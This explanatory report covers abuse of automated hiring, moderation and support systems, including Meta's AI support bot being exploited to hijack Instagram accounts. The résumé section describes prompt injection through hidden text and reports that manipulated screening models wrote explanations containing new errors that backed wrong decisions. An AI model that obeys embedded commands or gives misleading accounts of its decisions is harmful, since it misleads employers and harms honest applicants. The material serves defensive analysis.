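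Whether an in-person check is worth its cost depends on how common impostors are. In the Massachusetts case, about 100 companies suffered $3 million in damage, an average of $30,000 each. If a meeting cost $100 and always exposed an impostor, it would pay for itself when at least one remote hire in 300 was an impostor. Many ordinary companies probably face a lower risk, but the calculation leaves out the harm to identity theft victims and to national security.

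Stricter checks can also burden honest applicants. A long journey to an office could exclude people who chose remote work because of a disability or where they live, though American rules already let an employer appoint a representative to inspect documents. The FBI also warned that crude filters would screen out qualified people. Holland & Knight advise employers to apply the same procedure to everyone in similar roles and to look for objective signs, such as inconsistent identity data or an odd request about shipping a device. A manager who relied on distrust of foreign-sounding names would turn away honest applicants and miss a North Korean worker using a stolen American name.

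### When a good application costs nothing to write

Confirming an applicant's identity does not show that he can do the job. Employers often first judge his ability from a written application, whose usefulness used to depend partly on the effort it took to write.

Suppose a freelance job would bring a worker a profit of $100, and a letter tailored to the job raises his chance of getting it by ten percentage points, so the letter is worth $10 to him. If writing it takes a capable worker $6 worth of time and a weaker one $14, only the capable worker will write it, and an employer can reasonably treat a tailored letter as a sign of ability. Economists call this a costly signal. When AI lets both workers produce the letter in almost no time, both send one, and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

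Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for single tasks. They used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before AI writing tools became common, an application that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Most of these jobs were small, with bids between $30 and $250. Workers who put more effort into an application tended to tailor it more closely, and they were more likely to complete the job.

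These relationships weakened sharply or disappeared once AI tools had spread. Employers put much less value on tailored applications, which no longer predicted successful work. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, better-tailored ones tended to have taken less effort. The effort of writing applications had filtered applicants, although nobody had designed it to, much as the clerk's limit of thirty cases a day had restrained fraud at the benefits office.

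Galdin and Silbert then simulated the pre-AI market with no information in the applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most capable fifth of workers 19% less often and the least capable fifth 14% more often. Workers' reputations and other visible characteristics were a poor substitute for the missing information, because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. The percentages come from a model of one website, so actual hiring after AI arrived may have changed by more or less.

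Using AI to write an honest letter is not fraud, but capable workers lost the most in the simulation. Employers were slightly better off, because a 5% fall in average wages made up for the weaker workers they hired. Employers may therefore have little reason to pay for a better test.

### Hidden text in résumés

Some applicants go further and add text to their résumés that only software will read, such as white letters on a white page or a list of skills shrunk until no person can see it. If an AI system reads the résumé, this can be a form of prompt injection, which means placing text in an AI system's input to change what the system does.

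*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that also took part in the research. The detector first looked for tiny or camouflaged text, then asked a language model whether each passage was a deliberate attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

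Manual checks suggested that roughly 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms, such as decorative text or leftovers from converting a file. A second detector found some cases that the first had missed, so 1% is still a reasonable estimate. Reviewers found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both detectors had passed, but a sample that small could easily miss a problem affecting 1% or 2% of such résumés.

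In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text contained only professional content, mostly lists of skills, and no instructions to the AI. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, when older software searched résumés for keywords. Some applicants may have had the skills they listed, but the hidden text still misleads an employer, because a recruiter who opens the résumé cannot see the text that the software processed and won't know to ask about it.

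The share of résumés with hidden text has fallen since 2024. In the company's long-term records, it stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and dropped to 0.67% by late 2025. In a separate set of recent applications, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. Yet the estimated number of such résumés each month rose over the same period because the company received so many more applications. With the share down by about a third, applications had to grow by more than half for that number to rise. Recruiters may therefore receive more doctored résumés even though each applicant is less likely to send one.

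### Whether the hidden text works

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether hidden text got anyone an interview, but several experiments have tested its effect on AI models. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added hidden material to real professional profiles and recorded how often a model raised its rating of the candidate. Keywords were usually the weakest method. They raised the rating between 7% and 23% of the time in ten of the twelve model set-ups, but 82% and 94% of the time in the other two, which used versions of GPT-5 that reasoned little before answering. When GPT-5 Mini reasoned at length, the success rate fell from 94% to 9%.

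Hidden text that claimed the employer had relaxed the job's requirements worked better, with success rates from 33% to almost 100%. Mu and colleagues also looked at the small set of candidates whom three human reviewers had all judged unsuitable. The models rejected about 95% of them when nobody had tampered with the profiles, but accepted 42% as possible or strong matches when someone had.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how two models ranked ten candidates for an IT support job. When the candidates were equally qualified and one résumé described its owner as exceptionally well qualified, that candidate rose by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. A direct instruction to rank the candidate first raised them 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. This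 instruction could also lift candidates with five years' experience above others with ten.

The advantage disappeared as more applicants used the trick. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it was close to zero once about eight of the ten résumés contained the added text. In benefit fraud, a thousand copies of a successful false claim can all be paid, but only one job applicant can come first, so each new imitator reduces what the others gain. An honest applicant may still rank below those who use the trick.

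These two studies used models that are now outdated, and neither tracked a real employer's decisions. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), a more recent test of four models, found that clearly separating the résumé from the employer's instructions could cut the rate at which models followed embedded commands from about 96% to below 6%. A simple warning was enough for one model, but another still followed the commands when the researchers marked every gap between the résumé's words.

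Roy and colleagues also checked the models' explanations. In all 93 cases where an unauthorised request from a user or inside a résumé reversed a decision, the explanation contained new errors. One model changed its record to show that a candidate met requirements he did not meet. A recruiter who read only the explanation would have found support for the wrong decision.

Defences can also harm honest applicants. When Mu and colleagues told a model to reject anyone who tried to cheat, the share of untampered profiles it accepted fell from 46% to 34%. Combining that rule with special training stopped more attacks but reduced the share to 27%. Removing invisible text before the model reads the résumé, as Mu and colleagues also recommend, is safer because an applicant whose file contains a harmless hidden watermark loses nothing. Zhang and colleagues' faster detector cost about $20 to run on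 the whole collection, so even a small employer could afford something similar, though it would not catch lies in visible text.

### AI interviews with 70,000 applicants

This is not a reason for employers to avoid AI in hiring. The best evidence in favour of using it comes from an experiment at a recruitment company that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes how the experiment randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice system, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and the applicant's test results before deciding whether to make an offer.

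The company received 70,884 applications. The main results compare the 53,660 that went directly to a human or an AI interviewer, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment. Recruiters made offers to 8.70% of the applicants interviewed by people and 9.73% of those interviewed by the AI, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), the later version of the study, found no fall in the productivity of those hired.

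The AI covered more of the planned topics and collected more of the information that recruiters used. Applicants who had a choice picked it 78% of the time. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 6.0% with human interviewers to 3.3% with the AI. Technical problems affected 7% of the AI interviews, and another 5% of applicants ended the conversation because they did not want to talk to a machine. After the experiment, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company, which had not been involved in analysing the results.

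The experiment is strong evidence that software can take over the questioning without making ordinary hiring worse, as long as a person still makes the decision. It reveals little about a system under attack, because Jabarian and Henkel did not send in impostors or measure how many applicants used false identities. Average results among ordinary applicants cannot predict what an attacker who adapts to the system will do. The AI's consistency might help someone who studies its questions in advance, although the human recruiters worked from the same interview guide.

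The measures of success would also have missed the North Korean workers. A developer who wants to earn a steady salary for his government will accept the offer, start on time and try to stay. If his work is good, he will look like an excellent hire in the employer's records.

Applicants who received an offer in the Philippines still had to pass separate validation checks before they could start. Another employer could also let AI conduct its interviews and use some of the time saved to meet the people it is about to hire. It may save less time than it first appears, because recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

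## Automated content moderation and its abuse

Content moderation is the work of finding and removing posts, advertisements and accounts that break a platform's rules. Users of Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, produce hundreds of billions of posts and other items every three months, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), so software has to do most of the checking. Human reviewers, many of them contractors, see only a small part. People on social media exploit this software by getting it to remove an opponent's posts or suspend his account.

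Attackers can exploit automated moderation in two ways. A swindler disguises a banned advertisement until the software approves it, while a political group makes an innocent account look guilty until the software suspends it. A fraudulent benefit claim fails if it is refused, but someone attacking a moderation system may want the software to block an account.

### One threshold, two weaknesses

Suppose software scores every post from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to break the rules, and removes any post that reaches a threshold. Of 100,000 posts, 1,000 break the rules. A typical scam scores 97, and each disguise the scammer adds lowers that score by 5 points. A typical innocent post scores 20, and each false report against it adds 5 points.

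| | Remove at 90 | Remove at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed, of 1,000 | 700 | 950 |
| Innocent posts removed, of 99,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Disguises a scammer needs | 2 | 8 |
| False reports needed to remove an innocent post | 14 | 8 |

The higher threshold protects innocent users but makes it easier for the scammer to avoid removal, and the lower one does the opposite. Human reviewers let the platform avoid this choice. It can remove posts that score 90 or more, leave those below 60 alone and send the 1,150 in between to reviewers. If they judge them all correctly, the platform removes 950 bad posts and only 100 innocent ones. The scammer now needs eight disguises, and an attacker who files eight false reports only sends the post to a reviewer, who can see that nothing is wrong with it.

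Meta loosened its moderation in January 2025, when it announced steps to allow more speech and began to use automated removal more selectively. By the third quarter, about one removal in ten was a mistake, and Meta said that mistakes had been falling. But by Meta's figures, nudity and violent images had become more common on Facebook and Instagram. Social Media Today saw this as a result of the looser moderation, while Meta attributed it largely to changes in how it trained the reviewers who label the samples behind the figures. The published totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

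### When the reviewers went home

In March 2020 the pandemic forced YouTube and Facebook to send their reviewers home and rely more on software. This was a natural experiment in moderation with less human review, because an outside event caused the change.

According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company chose to let software remove more videos by itself, even though this meant more mistakes. The alternative was to limit removals to what its remaining staff could review, which would have left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

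TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter (2020) give the totals from YouTube's report. The Facebook and Instagram counts come from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* by Rosen (2020), the Facebook executive in charge of moderation, and from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020).

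| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: videos removed | under 6 million | 11.4 million |
| YouTube: appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| YouTube: videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Facebook: action on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Facebook: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Instagram: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
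| Instagram: action on child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1 million | 479,000 |

YouTube's removals and appeals both roughly doubled, so its users were about as likely to appeal a removal as before. But half of the appeals succeeded, up from a quarter. In a normal three months, YouTube's reviewers cleared millions of videos that the software had flagged, and without the reviewers, some videos like these came down.

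The number of wrongful removals is unknown. Users appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and those whose videos broke no rule were probably more likely to appeal, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of all removals were mistakes. YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for most videos that no person had reviewed. That spared innocent users some harm but also gave them less reason to appeal.

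At Facebook the effect varied by type of content. Rosen credited better software, including in Spanish, Arabic and Burmese, for the rise in action on hate speech. He blamed the shortage of reviewers for the falls in the table's other categories, where Facebook relied heavily on people to judge the material and to help improve the software that finds near-identical copies. But the shortage can't explain the whole decline. Facebook's count for suicide and self-injury content had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and most of that quarter had passed before the reviewers left.

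Facebook also largely stopped offering appeals. It still found some mistakes itself, restoring without any appeal 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorism and 135,000 it had removed as organised hate. But the reviewers had also supplied the evidence of how well the checking worked, and Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) notes that losing them left the company unable to estimate how common some violations were.

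The experiment was poorly controlled. The pandemic changed what people posted, both companies relied on software that was improving, and removals rise when there is more to remove. It also provides little evidence about adaptive attackers, since neither company reported whether anyone had exploited the reviewers' absence.

### Royalties for other people's songs

YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with recordings that copyright owners have supplied. When it finds a match, the owner can have the video removed or collect its advertising revenue. Even when the match is accurate, the money can go to the wrong person, because the system identifies the song but relies on an unverified claim about who owns it.

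Two men, Jose Teran and Webster Batista Fernandez, exploited this through a company called MediaMuv. They looked for songs that were earning their owners nothing on YouTube, uploaded their own copies and claimed the existing videos, according to a plea agreement cited in Hypebot's *YouTube Scammer who fraudulently obtained $23 million in royalties pleads guilty*. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, reports in *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023) that they falsely claimed more than 50,000 songs and received about $23.4 million. That averages less than $470 a song, a loss many musicians might not notice.

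TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* reports that MediaMuv had no direct access to Content ID and worked through a trusted company that did. YouTube may have relied on that company to vet its clients, much as checkers rely on each other when they know that somebody else will look at the same case. A small human check might have exposed the scheme. If nearly all the claims were false, contacting the artists behind ten randomly chosen songs would very probably have been enough.

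Teran received 70 months in prison and Batista 46. After hundreds of artists came forward, the court ordered the men to pay $3.3 million in restitution, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*. That is about a seventh of what they took. Nobody outside YouTube knows how often others abuse the system.

### Getting an opponent suspended

Copyright claims can also silence people. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists’ pages through false copyright claims* (2026) describes attacks on groups that collect videos of violence during Bangladesh's July 2024 uprising. Prosecutors are using some of this material at the country's International Crimes Tribunal. In February 2026, Meta suspended the main Facebook page of one group, the July Revolutionary Alliance, which had about 547,000 followers.

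The group's co-founder said an account had threatened to bring down the whole page unless the group deleted certain posts. Within two days, copyright claims arrived against about seven posts. Meta removed the posts and then suspended the page. When the group contacted the people named as complainants, they said they had not filed the claims. Meta could also have asked them through an independent channel, instead of relying on the email address in the complaint.

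Global Voices relied mainly on screenshots and the groups' own accounts of what happened. The alliance did not claim to own everything it posted, so a real owner could have had grounds to complain. It is also unclear whether software or a person accepted the claims. American copyright law protects platforms that remove material promptly after a formal complaint, which gives even a careful reviewer a reason to remove material before checking the complaint.

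Attackers can also abuse moderation systems without making a copyright claim. MFRR's *Serbia* (2026), a statement by a coalition of press freedom groups, says that Serbian journalists recorded at least 12 coordinated attacks on Instagram accounts between 8 and 30 January 2026. Dozens of fake profiles filed false reports against two photojournalists, and Instagram suspended both. Other attackers sent news outlets thousands of fake followers, which the outlets could hardly control, to make them appear to be breaking the rules against artificial activity.

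The best evidence that human review helped comes from SHARE Foundation's *Instagram Sabotage* (2026), which collected testimony from 20 affected users. Most eventually reached a human reviewer, and Instagram then promptly restored their accounts. The attackers typically struck on Friday evenings, probably to delay a response. Some victims also had international organisations pressing their case with Meta, help that an ordinary user would not have.

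The exact trigger remains unproven. One organisation lost its account without any surge in followers, and at least one news outlet had a surge and kept its account. Testimony from victims also cannot show how many similar attacks failed, and Instagram may be stopping most of them.

Evidence from Bangladesh suggests that attackers share techniques that work. Dismislab's *Send. Unsent. Suspended* examined five journalists and activists whose Facebook accounts Meta suspended on 21 and 22 May 2026, soon after strangers had contacted them. In three cases, Meta cited its rule against sexual solicitation. A network that supports the party ousted in the uprising publicly claimed responsibility for a wider campaign of this kind, and Dismislab found about a dozen online videos teaching the technique. Restoring an account does not prevent the same attack from working again. One journalist was suspended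 a second time on 30 June, after a message from the same profile, and recovered her account on 10 July.

Dismislab could not establish whether AI made these decisions, and Meta did not answer its questions.

### Scam advertisements that Meta suspected

Meta's handling of fraudulent advertising shows the opposite weakness, in which banned material gets through. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described a cache of internal Meta documents in an article reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to one document, Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year. Another contained a projection that scams and banned goods together would bring in about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion.

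Meta's software had flagged many of these advertisers. But the company banned an advertiser only if the software calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold higher advertising rates to discourage them.

With a 95% threshold for bans, advertisers whom the software rates 94% likely to be fraudulent can go on advertising. If its estimates are accurate, 94 of every 100 such advertisers are swindlers and 6 are honest businesses. The threshold is right only if banning an honest business does 19 times as much harm as leaving a swindler in place. That ratio might be defensible for a shop that depends on Facebook for its customers, but it is harder to defend when each swindler can rob many people.

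Automation and staff cuts both contributed to scams on Meta's platforms. Automation let Meta sell more advertising than any staff could inspect, and its system for personalising advertisements showed more scams to people who had clicked on one. In 2023, Meta laid off everyone on a team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Safety staff estimated that year that users messaged by fraudsters were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

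But people decided how to act on the software's warnings, and some of those decisions concerned revenue. According to the documents, some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million. Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk, according to another document. Even if the team had blocked no honest advertisers, the limit would have let it remove less than 4% of that income.

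Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad, because it included many legitimate advertisements, but did not give a corrected one. He said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. According to Stone, user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and tests of the higher prices had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue.

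A second Reuters article, from December 2025, provides the best evidence for separating the two causes. Meta found that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned material. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The scammers may also have changed their methods. But Meta had already halved the share with the tools it had, so the limits of automation cannot explain most of the rebound.

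The Chinese case also complicates the argument for human review. When software flagged an advertisement from one of Meta's favoured agencies, the advertisement stayed online until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. An internal document described the delay as "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives". The review did not serve as a human checkpoint because advertisements could run without waiting for it. The software was often right, so the delay for human review often protected scammers.

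Like the lenders that earned fees on government-backed loans, Meta collected the revenue while others bore most of the losses. One document listed expected fines of up to $1 billion, much less than the advertisements earned.

### Meta's plan to use fewer reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI for moderation over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Meta (2026), which also introduced an AI assistant for account problems, gave these results from early tests:

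- The AI found twice as much content that broke the rules on adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes.
- It stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, which no review team had caught.
- User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- Views of advertisements containing scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

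Meta's AI systems can do some moderation work that people do badly. In one test, the AI prevented an account theft by linking a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile. Each change would have looked harmless to a human reviewer. The systems also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company will compare each AI system with its most experienced reviewers and let the system take over only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods in every test. People will still write the rules, train and evaluate the systems, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and handle reports to the police.

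By June, large language models at Meta were handling about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that Meta wanted AI to handle 90% of tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta said the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. One insider said the models still removed harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast change.

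The Financial Times also reported that Meta expected the plan to save billions of dollars a year, though Meta said its reason was quality. The plan coincided with wider cuts. RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors* cited a Reuters report that Meta might lay off a fifth of its staff or more to help pay for AI, though a spokesperson called the report speculative. In May, Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, some in the teams responsible for safety.

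Meta's own figures have improved modestly since the plan began. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of correct removals in the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. In the third quarter of 2025, the figures were just over 90% and 87%. A 60% cut in mistakes across all of Facebook's removals would have reduced the share of wrong removals from about 10% to 4%, but it was still about 9%. The smaller overall gain is not surprising, because the test covered one type of content and the AI has not yet replaced all the older methods.

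Nudity on Facebook also fell from about 0.10% of views to 0.07%, which Meta credited to language models. Part of that drop may come from a change in measurement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had said in March that the company was starting to use AI to estimate how common violations were, and that its next reports would reflect this. If the AI that estimates violations misses the same posts as the AI that removes violations, the reported figures will be too low.

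The March report also disclosed that, for a short time in late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. A fault in shared software can affect every user at once, while a confused reviewer's mistakes are limited to the cases she handles.

None of these figures measures how well moderation resists deliberate abuse. The five Bangladeshi suspensions came two months after Meta reported fewer mistakes on sexual solicitation, the rule it cited in three of them. Even if AI made those decisions, they are compatible with Meta's report, because five suspensions would not noticeably change an average over millions of decisions.

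### What reviewers could realistically check

No workforce could review everything users post on Meta's platforms. If users produced 200 billion items in three months and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, Meta would need about 3.5 million full-time reviewers. Checking one item in a hundred would still take 35,000 reviewers.

Moderation can also harm reviewers, who may spend their days looking at killings and child abuse. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026), an article critical of Meta's cuts, says that moderation has long depended on underpaid workers and "outsourced trauma", but it does not measure the harm. Still, Meta has a good case for letting software take on repetitive reviews of graphic material, because better pay or more reviewers would not make the images less disturbing.

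These arguments are much stronger for the first review of a post than for appeals. YouTube received 325,000 appeals in the spring of 2020, when it relied most heavily on software. At ten minutes each, about 115 full-time reviewers could have handled them. Facebook is larger, and AI makes it easy for swindlers to write convincing appeals, so the number of appeals today could be many times higher, though still tiny compared with the number of posts.

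Meta has promised that people will still make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account, but this helps only if the user can reach them. Two of the five Bangladeshis had not recovered their accounts when Dismislab published its findings, and one of these two had paid for Meta's verification service, which promises extra support.

An appeal also comes after the damage, and a news outlet that loses its account on a Friday evening may be unable to post about protests that weekend. Meta could require a person to approve the suspension of established news accounts before it takes effect. But thieves also hijack established accounts. Horwitz described a Canadian air force recruiter whose stolen account advertised a cryptocurrency scam for about a month while her friends reported it more than 100 times. One former colleague lost C$40,000. If an account appears to be stolen,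 a quick temporary freeze would do less harm than waiting for a reviewer, as long as the real owner could reach a reviewer soon afterward.

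## AI agents that can change accounts and move money

An AI agent that works in customer support or accounting can do things that are harder to undo than removing a post, such as giving a stranger control of an account or paying a false invoice. It also has more power than the people who ask it for help. A customer can change the email address on her own account, but a support agent may be able to change it on anyone's. An outsider who gets the agent to act on a false request can use that power.

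### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program that misuses its power in this way a confused deputy. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the software architect Norm Hardy. It describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's text into instructions for the machine, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging notes, and the compiler wrote over it.

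The compiler had two kinds of authority, the customer's and its own. It needed its own to record statistics but should have used only the customer's to write his notes, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

Hardy explained why the obvious repairs fail. A rule against naming the billing file protects only that file, so somebody has to extend the rule whenever the company adds another. A rule against naming anything in the directory blocks people with a good reason to write there. The engineers added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and give permission to write to it. A customer could then give the compiler a token for his own file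 but not for the billing file, because he would never have had that token.

The code that wrote the debugging notes was correct when it was first written. It became dangerous when the engineers later gave the compiler its extra permission. To foresee the problem, they would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file. Companies that connect an AI assistant to their existing systems face the same task on a larger scale.

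### A faster remedy for locked-out users

Meta had good reasons to automate account recovery. In a March 2024 letter, a group of state attorneys general told the company they had seen a "dramatic and persistent spike" in complaints about stolen Facebook and Instagram accounts (NAAG, *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts*). They described the complaints as a substantial drain on their offices' resources. According to NAAG's *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call on Meta*, users were turning to their attorneys general because they struggled to get help from Meta.

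Meta employees could also restore the accounts of friends, relatives and celebrities through an internal system called Oops, but that system was open to abuse as well. Dawn's *Meta confirms axing dozens for taking over Facebook accounts*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had fired or disciplined more than two dozen employees and contractors in a year over improper account takeovers. Fox Business' *Meta fires several employees, security guards for 'hijacking user accounts'* adds that some allegedly took thousands of dollars in bribes from hackers.

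In December 2025, Meta admitted that its support "hasn't always met expectations" and announced that it was testing an AI support assistant. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reported that AI had helped raise the success rate for recovering hacked accounts by more than 30% in the United States and Canada that year. Meta gave no starting rate, so this relative increase could mean a rise from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%.

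Meta launched the assistant widely on 19 March 2026, promising replies in under five seconds. Meta's *Customer support* page advertised "Solutions, not just suggestions", and the assistant could reset passwords as well as answer questions. Meta began offering it to some people locked out of their accounts.

Thieves began to exploit Instagram's AI-assisted recovery tool four weeks later. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record that the breach began on 17 April, that Meta discovered it on 31 May and that it affected 20,225 people. A user who could not log in could ask the tool to email a password reset link. The system should have confirmed that the email address belonged to the account, but it sent the link to whatever address the person gave. A stranger could then choose a new password and lock the owner out.

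The victims included the cosmetics chain Sephora. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that hackers defaced the Obama White House's Instagram account and the account of the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. The hackers also said they had taken short account names worth more than half a million dollars in total.

Meta regards 20,225 as the maximum number of people affected. It counted people without two-factor authentication whose password was reset through the tool and whose account was probably then accessed. SecurityWeek explained that some of those resets may have been made by the real owners to recover their accounts.

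If most were thefts, thieves took an average of about 450 accounts a day for more than six weeks. Meta discovered the breach on the day instructions began to spread widely on the messaging service Telegram. Some hackers had probably known about the flaw for much longer. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites Telegram messages suggesting that the flaw had existed for several months.

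If Meta was measuring how many users recovered their accounts, that would help explain why it was slow to discover the thefts. A thief asked for a link, received it, set a password and logged in, as a legitimate user would. Unless somebody compared the new address with the old one, the theft would have looked like a successful recovery. In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, victims said they had no way to take their problem to a human. Their complaints might otherwise have alerted Meta sooner.

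### A missing check or a gullible assistant

Meta told the Maine attorney general that the tool had "functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in a separate part of the software, which had failed to compare the address offered with the one on the account. If that is right, Meta needed a hard-coded check that compares the two addresses before sending a link, whatever the assistant concludes from the conversation.

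Some security researchers put more of the blame on the assistant. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI chatbots are as eager to help and as vulnerable to persuasion as human support staff. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) suggested that Meta had given the chatbot permission to change accounts without teaching it to verify who was asking. On this view, Meta needed a model that was better at recognising and refusing suspicious requests.

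The evidence favours the missing check as the explanation. The thieves in the published examples did little persuading; they named an account and asked the assistant to link a new email address to it. The programmer Willison (2026) thought that this hardly amounted to prompt injection, and faulted Meta for letting a support bot skip the whole recovery process. An honest victim might also make the same request if a thief had changed the email address on her account. Even an excellent model cannot tell her from a thief by the request alone, because both may write the same words.

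A better model would still help against clumsier attempts, but attackers can make up for a low success rate by trying more often. If a model refuses 99% of false requests, an attacker who makes 10,000 of them still gets 100 accounts. If a better model refuses 99.9%, he gets 10, but he can get 100 again by making ten times as many requests. A working comparison of addresses would give him no accounts, however many requests he made.

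Hard-coded checks can also fail, as this case showed. According to Meta, the fault lay in ordinary software and affected every request of this kind. But engineers can test a hard-coded check in a way that they cannot test a model's judgement. If they had routinely tested what happened when someone requested a link at an unregistered address, they would have found the bug, and Meta could have repeated the test after every software change.

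Meta's explanation also leaves open whether the tool should have had so much power. SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* called the flaw a classic confused deputy. It quotes Dan Moore of FusionAuth, a company that makes login software, who argued that controlling what an AI agent may do is harder and more important than establishing who is asking. Hardy's remedy would limit the tool to choosing among the addresses already on the account, instead of accepting any address a user types. The tool would then be unable to send the link to a thief, however persuasive his request.

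Meta's repairs targeted the fault it had identified. The company disabled the chatbot and removed the faulty code path, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta planned to fix the address check before turning the tool back on, and to examine similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

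A strict email address check would shut out people who have lost their old email account, so they need another way to prove who they are. A video selfie may not be enough. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* cites a security blog's report that the attackers passed a video selfie check by running victims' public Instagram photographs through AI video generators.

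### The second lock

The attack failed against accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Early reports disagreed about this, and SecurityWeek's first article said the thieves had got past it. Meta later said they could log in only if the owner had not turned it on. Meta's count of victims can't be used to confirm this, because it excluded everyone who had turned it on. The hackers who released the video gave better evidence. They said their method had failed against every account with this protection, and they had no obvious reason to understate what they could do.

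The second factor worked because it did not depend on the assistant. The login page required a code from the owner's phone regardless of what the assistant had done, and a thief who had supplied his own email address still did not control that phone.

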